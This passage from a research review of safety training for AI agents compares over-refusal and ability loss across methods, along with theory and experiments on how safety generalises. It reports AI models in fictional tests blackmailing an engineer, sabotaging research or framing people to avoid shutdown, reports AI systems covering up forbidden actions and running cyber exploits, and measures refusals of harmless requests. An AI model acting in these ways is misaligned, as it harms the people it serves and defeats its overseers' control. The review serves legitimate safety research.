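| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 | −7.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | −3.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 | −0.7 | +2.5 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 | −1.9 | −1.2 |

The average tax falls from 3.5 points with SFT to 0.4 with OPSA. But OPSA still lowered both mathematics scores in all five models, by as much as 11.6 points in the smallest. The average rose in two Qwen models only because their coding scores rose by 4 to 11 points. OPSA also raised over-refusal in every model.

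Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), a second team, got less encouraging results with OPSA. *EOPSA* compares several methods on three reasoning models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows each method's average results over the three models.

| Safety training | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | Fall in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0.9% | – |
| RL with GRPO | 88.1% | 9.7% | 2.2 |
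| SFT on 1,000 examples (STAR-1) | 91.0% | 21.7% | 2.7 |
| SFT on the model's own answers (ThinkSafe) | 81.0% | 3.2% | 1.7 |
| OPSA | 92.9% | 9.9% | 1.6 |
| EOPSA | 95.1% | 9.0% | 0.5 |

OPSA made the models safer than ThinkSafe did, but ability fell by almost the same amount. On-policy training alone may therefore not reduce this loss much, or its benefit may depend on the model and settings.

EOPSA keeps self-distillation but trains on far fewer tokens than OPSA. Liu and colleagues found that many of the largest disagreements between student and teacher were only differences of style, unrelated to safety. They therefore update the model only where the preferred next words differ in a way that matters for safety, such as "check" instead of "make". In the smallest model, this left about 7 tokens per answer, compared with about 800 for OPSA.

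EOPSA also keeps the student's answers short at first, because the teacher often can't make an answer safe after it has been unsafe for a long time. It allows longer answers once the teacher can turn at least 75% of the unfinished ones into safe ones. These changes nearly removed the measured tax, though a one-point difference is within the noise on some of the tests. On the 7-billion-parameter model, over-refusal was still 14.6%.

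Both teams measured both failures, but only in chat. This limitation matters more for self-distillation than for most methods, because self-distillation relies on safety being decided early in the answer. When someone asks for help with a crime, the decision comes early, but the office agent may get a harmless request to free up disk space and reach the dangerous command thousands of tokens later.

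### How much safety data is enough?

When safety is trained alongside the tasks, how much task performance is lost and how quickly safety weakens depend on the mix of examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that when LLaMA models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred in all, made them substantially safer without much loss on standard tests. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. The study measured both unsafe responses and mistaken refusals in chat.

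Over-refusal depends on both the number of safety examples and the rest of the training data, particularly whether that data includes harmless requests that look harmful. Training on STAR-1, which has only 1,000 examples, led to refusals of 13% to 29% of harmless requests, depending on the model. A Lagrange multiplier could automatically adjust the weight on harmful compliance, but over-refusal would need its own limit.

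Sun and colleagues train reasoning models with RL on a mix of harmful requests, reasoning problems and harmless requests. Their safety reward has four parts: the model must assess the request's safety in its reasoning, avoid harmful content, keep its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offer useful advice where it can. They also edit the gradients to protect reasoning. Compared with a step on reasoning alone, adding safety to a small step costs reasoning approximately

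−η × (safety gradient · reasoning gradient)

This is positive when the gradients conflict. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient, as PCGrad does, but leaves the reasoning gradient unchanged.

The one-sided rule protects reasoning but may sacrifice safety. In the earlier example, code can stand in for reasoning, with a gradient of (5, 0), and file safety has a gradient of (−2, 1).

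| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in code loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 15 | −5 |
| PCGrad, both gradients edited | (1, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Only the safety gradient edited | (5, 1) | 25 | −9 |

With equal weights, the one-sided rule makes the agent less safe than the plain sum does. Safety would improve only if the weight on code were below 0.1. Sun and colleagues reduce the problem by training on the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, but the rule guarantees only that safety training won't harm reasoning, so reasoning training can still harm safety. They report better safety and less over-refusal, with no loss of reasoning, on models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters.

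### Safety in Beam

Beam's training combines all three approaches. Reflection AI filtered some unsafe material out of the pretraining data, trained safety alongside conversation and other skills in the alignment specialist model, and then merged that model with the agentic specialist.

Reflection AI built the alignment specialist's safety examples, 1.6% of its SFT data, in rounds. In each round it trained a model, looked for prompts that made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the next round's data. To write the answers, it gave a model its safety policy and sampled several responses to each request. A judge discarded responses that made either mistake, and a second model rewrote the reasoning in the rest so that it didn't recite the policy. The training examples left out the policy, so Beam had to learn the policy's principles.

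Reflection AI gave safety a fixed weight of 5% in the RL mix. To earn the reward, the model had to answer harmless requests and either refuse harmful ones or redirect to something safe. The tasks included long conversations, attempts to trick the model, and dangerous tool calls, for which the judge also saw which action would be unsafe. Reflection AI dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably after SFT.

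There were five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would have passed five sixths of the tasks. Each harmless task still pushes the model towards answering, but far more tasks push it towards refusing.

The results moved the same way. The first two rows of this table are approximate, calculated from the relative change that Reflection AI reports at each stage.

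| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment specialist after SFT | about 86% | about 83% |
| Alignment specialist after RL | about 93% | about 74% |
| Beam, after merging by distillation | 88.9% | 81.5% |

RL made the specialist safer but less helpful, and merging reversed more than half of both changes. Beam kept about 96% of the specialist's refusal rate, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose by more than half, from about 7% to 11%. Reflection AI saw the same pattern in earlier versions of the model. A developer who tested only the specialist would have overestimated both the safety of the final model and its over-refusal.

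With the same data and recipe, increasing the alignment specialist from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The over-refusal in the small models above may therefore come partly from their size.

Beam still refused or redirected 18.5% of harmless requests. Reflection AI averages this rate over categories of harm, so the requests probably concerned sensitive subjects. The rate for everyday requests should therefore be lower. Both of Beam's main figures come from conversations, so they don't measure how often it takes harmful actions.

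For the office agent, a high refusal rate also wouldn't prevent the main danger. When a user makes a harmless request, such as tidying a folder, the safe response is not to refuse but to do the work and ask before deleting anything. A reward that only distinguishes answers from refusals won't train the agent to do this.

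## Does safe behaviour learned on some tasks carry over to others?

Safe behaviour learned on some tasks sometimes carries over to others, but a developer can't rely on it. In Anthropic's experiments, safety training carried over to very different tests when the examples explained why an action was right, but much less well when they showed only the right actions.

The question matters most for a generalist agent, because users will give it tasks that its training never included. A safety loss and a limit on average harm are both calculated from training examples, so they cover only the tasks in those examples. Suppose all the office agent's file-safety examples involve folders on a laptop. Raising their weight tenfold may make the agent more careful with folders, but the loss still won't measure how safely it tidies up a customer database.

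### Why a safe method can be harder to predict

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that better training methods may not be enough to close this gap. They claim that the mapping an agent has to learn, from each task to a way of carrying it out, is often more complex when the agent must act safely, because it changes more sharply between similar tasks. For example, if a drone can ignore obstacles, moving its target slightly changes its best route only slightly, but if it has to avoid an obstacle, the same move can switch the best route from one side of the obstacle to the other.

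Their measure of this sharpness is the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of

change in the best behaviour ÷ change in the task

A hovering drone gives a small example. Let x be its distance from where it should be. Each second, half of this drift disappears by itself, the drone adds a correction u, and the wind adds a push w:

next x = 0.5x + u + w

The number q defines the task by setting how heavily drift counts relative to effort. The drone has to keep the sum of qx² + u² low, and its best correction is u = −kx for some number k. An ordinary controller assumes the wind's pushes are random and average zero, while a safe one prepares for the worst possible wind of a given total strength. The table shows the best k for each controller.

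| Task (q) | Ordinary k | Safe k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.266 | 0.50 |

Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the safe controller's k changes nearly five times as much as the ordinary controller's. Over the whole range from q = 0 to q = 1, the Lipschitz constants are 2 for the safe controller and 0.67 for the ordinary one.

A larger constant makes it harder to guess the right behaviour for a new task. If the training tasks are 0.1 apart, a new task between them is at most 0.05 from the nearest training task. Even if the agent has learned every training task perfectly, copying the nearest answer could make k wrong by 0.10 for the safe controller, but by only 0.03 for the ordinary one. The safe controller would need three times as many training tasks to get the same guarantee, or about nine times as many if two such numbers defined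 the task.

But the constant describes only the steepest part of the mapping. Above q = 0.25, the safe k stays at 0.50 while the ordinary k keeps rising, so the safe controller is easier to predict in that range.

Slutzky and colleagues proved a more general result for linear systems with many dimensions, where the task is a matrix of costs. Under certain conditions,

safe constant ÷ ordinary constant ≥ α³ ÷ [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)]

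Here ‖A‖ measures how much of the current state carries over to the next step, ‖B‖ measures the strength of the controls, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when the penalty on control effort is smaller. The factor α, at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of these three quantities line up in one direction.

In one set of simulations, α was 0.9, ‖B‖ was 0.5 and ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1, so the theorem's lower bound on the ratio of the safe constant to the ordinary one is 0.243 ÷ ‖A‖. With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe constant must be at least about 4.9 times the ordinary one. Once ‖A‖ is above 0.243, the bound is below 1, so the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. The estimated ratio was still consistently above 1 in the simulations, even in systems that violated the theorem's conditions.

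### Drones and customer records

To test the idea on neural networks, Slutzky and colleagues trained students to imitate either a safe teacher or an ordinary one that ignored safety. They then compared how well each student matched its teacher on new tasks.

In the drone experiment, a drone had to fly to a given point within two simulated seconds. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an adversary that pushed the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight. Each student learned from flights to 30 targets and was tested on 10 others. The researchers kept only runs in which the students had closely fitted their training data, so a poor fit to that data can't explain the differences.

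The second experiment used customer-management software. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned from transcripts by GPT-5.2, which worked either with seven safety rules in its prompt or without them. The rules required the agent to warn the user in cases such as these:

- before saving personal data or a deal worth more than $5,000;
- before creating a contact with no phone number or email address;
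- immediately before entering a suspicious value, such as a phone number without ten digits.

The 30 kinds of task included creating an account with a given name and email address. The student trained on 24 of them. It never saw the rules, so it had to infer them from the teacher's behaviour.

The table shows the errors in both experiments and in a linear system with 10 dimensions. "Familiar" means new situations within the training tasks. In the first three rows, an error of 10,000 would mean that the squared error equals the squared size of the teacher's action. The last row gives the share of actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

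| Setting | Safe teacher, familiar tasks | Safe teacher, new tasks | Ordinary teacher, familiar tasks | Ordinary teacher, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.2 | 4,018 | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Drone, forbidden cubes | 0.6 | 144.7 | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Drone, wind | 0.7 | 194.2 | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | 16.5% | 25.9% | 15.8% | 16.9% |

On familiar tasks, students of safe teachers did about as well as students of ordinary teachers. On new tasks, the safe teachers' students made six to eight times as much error as the others with the drone, and about 1.5 times as much with customer records.

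These errors measure how far a student departed from its teacher, not how much harm it did. With the forbidden cubes, the student's typical error on new targets was roughly 12% of the size of the teacher's action, compared with 5% for the ordinary teacher's student. An error of that size might or might not make the student fly into a cube.

Another problem with the customer-records result is that the warnings are free text, so a correct warning in different words counts as an error. About 12% of the safe teacher's recorded actions were extra steps taken to follow the rules, and most of these were presumably warnings. Differences in wording could therefore explain much of the nine-point gap on new tasks. Counting broken rules would be a better test.

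### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The theorem applies to language models only by analogy. Its tasks are matrices, which have a natural distance between them, but there is no obvious distance between "create an account" and "update a sales lead". The theorem also covers only one kind of safety, performing as well as possible under the worst disturbance. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation, so their results may not hold for agents that learn safety through RL.

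Some safety rules hardly depend on the task. For example, "Ask before deleting anything you did not create" is the same rule for code, travel and email. An agent that refused every request would be even easier to predict, but it would be useless. The argument is stronger for rules that require knowing details of the task, such as which phone numbers are invalid or which files a program still needs.

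The experiments support the narrower conclusion that an agent can behave safely in new situations within familiar tasks but unsafely on new tasks, even when its ability to do the work carries over. *SafeVLA* had a similar result with robots, where training in simple rooms gave poor protection in full houses.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic has had more success carrying safe behaviour over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI agent in a fictional company could misbehave to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

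Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar agent setting, the model therefore relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

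The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, using only answers in which the model behaved well. They then tried answers that also discussed the ethics of the choice. Finally, they tried a different kind of data, a "difficult advice" set in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in a chat. The model has no tools in these chats and does not face a dilemma itself.

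| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, although it looked much less like the tests. The model trained on it also misbehaved least overall in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, so a developer who relied on the original tests would have thought a model trained that way was much safer than it was.

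The quality of the answers in the advice data mattered far more than their subject, ethics. Claude had rewritten each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19%, close to the 22% before training.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later RL, but that RL was aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would survive long training on code or other tasks. Such training can weaken safety.

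A further test added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats. The model never needed the tools, but mixing these examples into the training data made its behaviour on the agent tests improve somewhat faster. Small changes to the setting of the training data can therefore help.

### How general is the improvement?

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of general safety, because it had trained on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on them, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

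Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update is a general assessment rather than a controlled experiment, but it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and from a team that investigates such failures.

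Training directly against known failures can also work better than the experiment with similar scenarios suggests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. For each failure, Claude tried to improve scores on several public tests while preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also reduced the failure on a held-out test, in long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, Claude worked on one known failure at a time, and becoming less deceptive on a new test of deception requires less generalization than behaving well in a situation nobody anticipated.

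### Choosing safety data

Both lines of evidence suggest that developers should test an agent on whole kinds of task that its safety training left out. Tests on new examples of familiar tasks would have missed the problem in the customer-records experiment, and tests on new blackmail scenarios would have missed it in Sonnet 4.5. The evidence also suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should cover more kinds of situation before adding near-copies of those already covered.

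Researchers disagree about how much training on a small, narrow set of examples can achieve. Slutzky and colleagues think more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, because the difficulty is partly inherent in safety. But Kutasov and colleagues changed how an agent acted by training it only to give advice.

One possible explanation is that the two teams studied different kinds of safety. "Don't blackmail people" applies in the same way to almost every task, while a rule about invalid phone numbers matters only where there are phone numbers to enter. The training data also differed, since the Llama model saw actions without the rules behind them, while Claude's training answers explained the principles. Slutzky and colleagues suggest that a better internal representation of tasks and safety could simplify the mapping between them, and learning the reasons for a rule may be one way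 to get that representation. But Claude Sonnet 4 was also far more capable, and neither team tested whether explanations would have helped the small Llama model.

The office agent needs both kinds of data. Advice about respecting other people's property might teach it to ask before destroying a user's work, but not that a particular command for copying a folder also deletes any files in the destination that are missing from the original. To learn that, the agent needs experience with many tools, including cases where an ordinary command has a destructive side effect.
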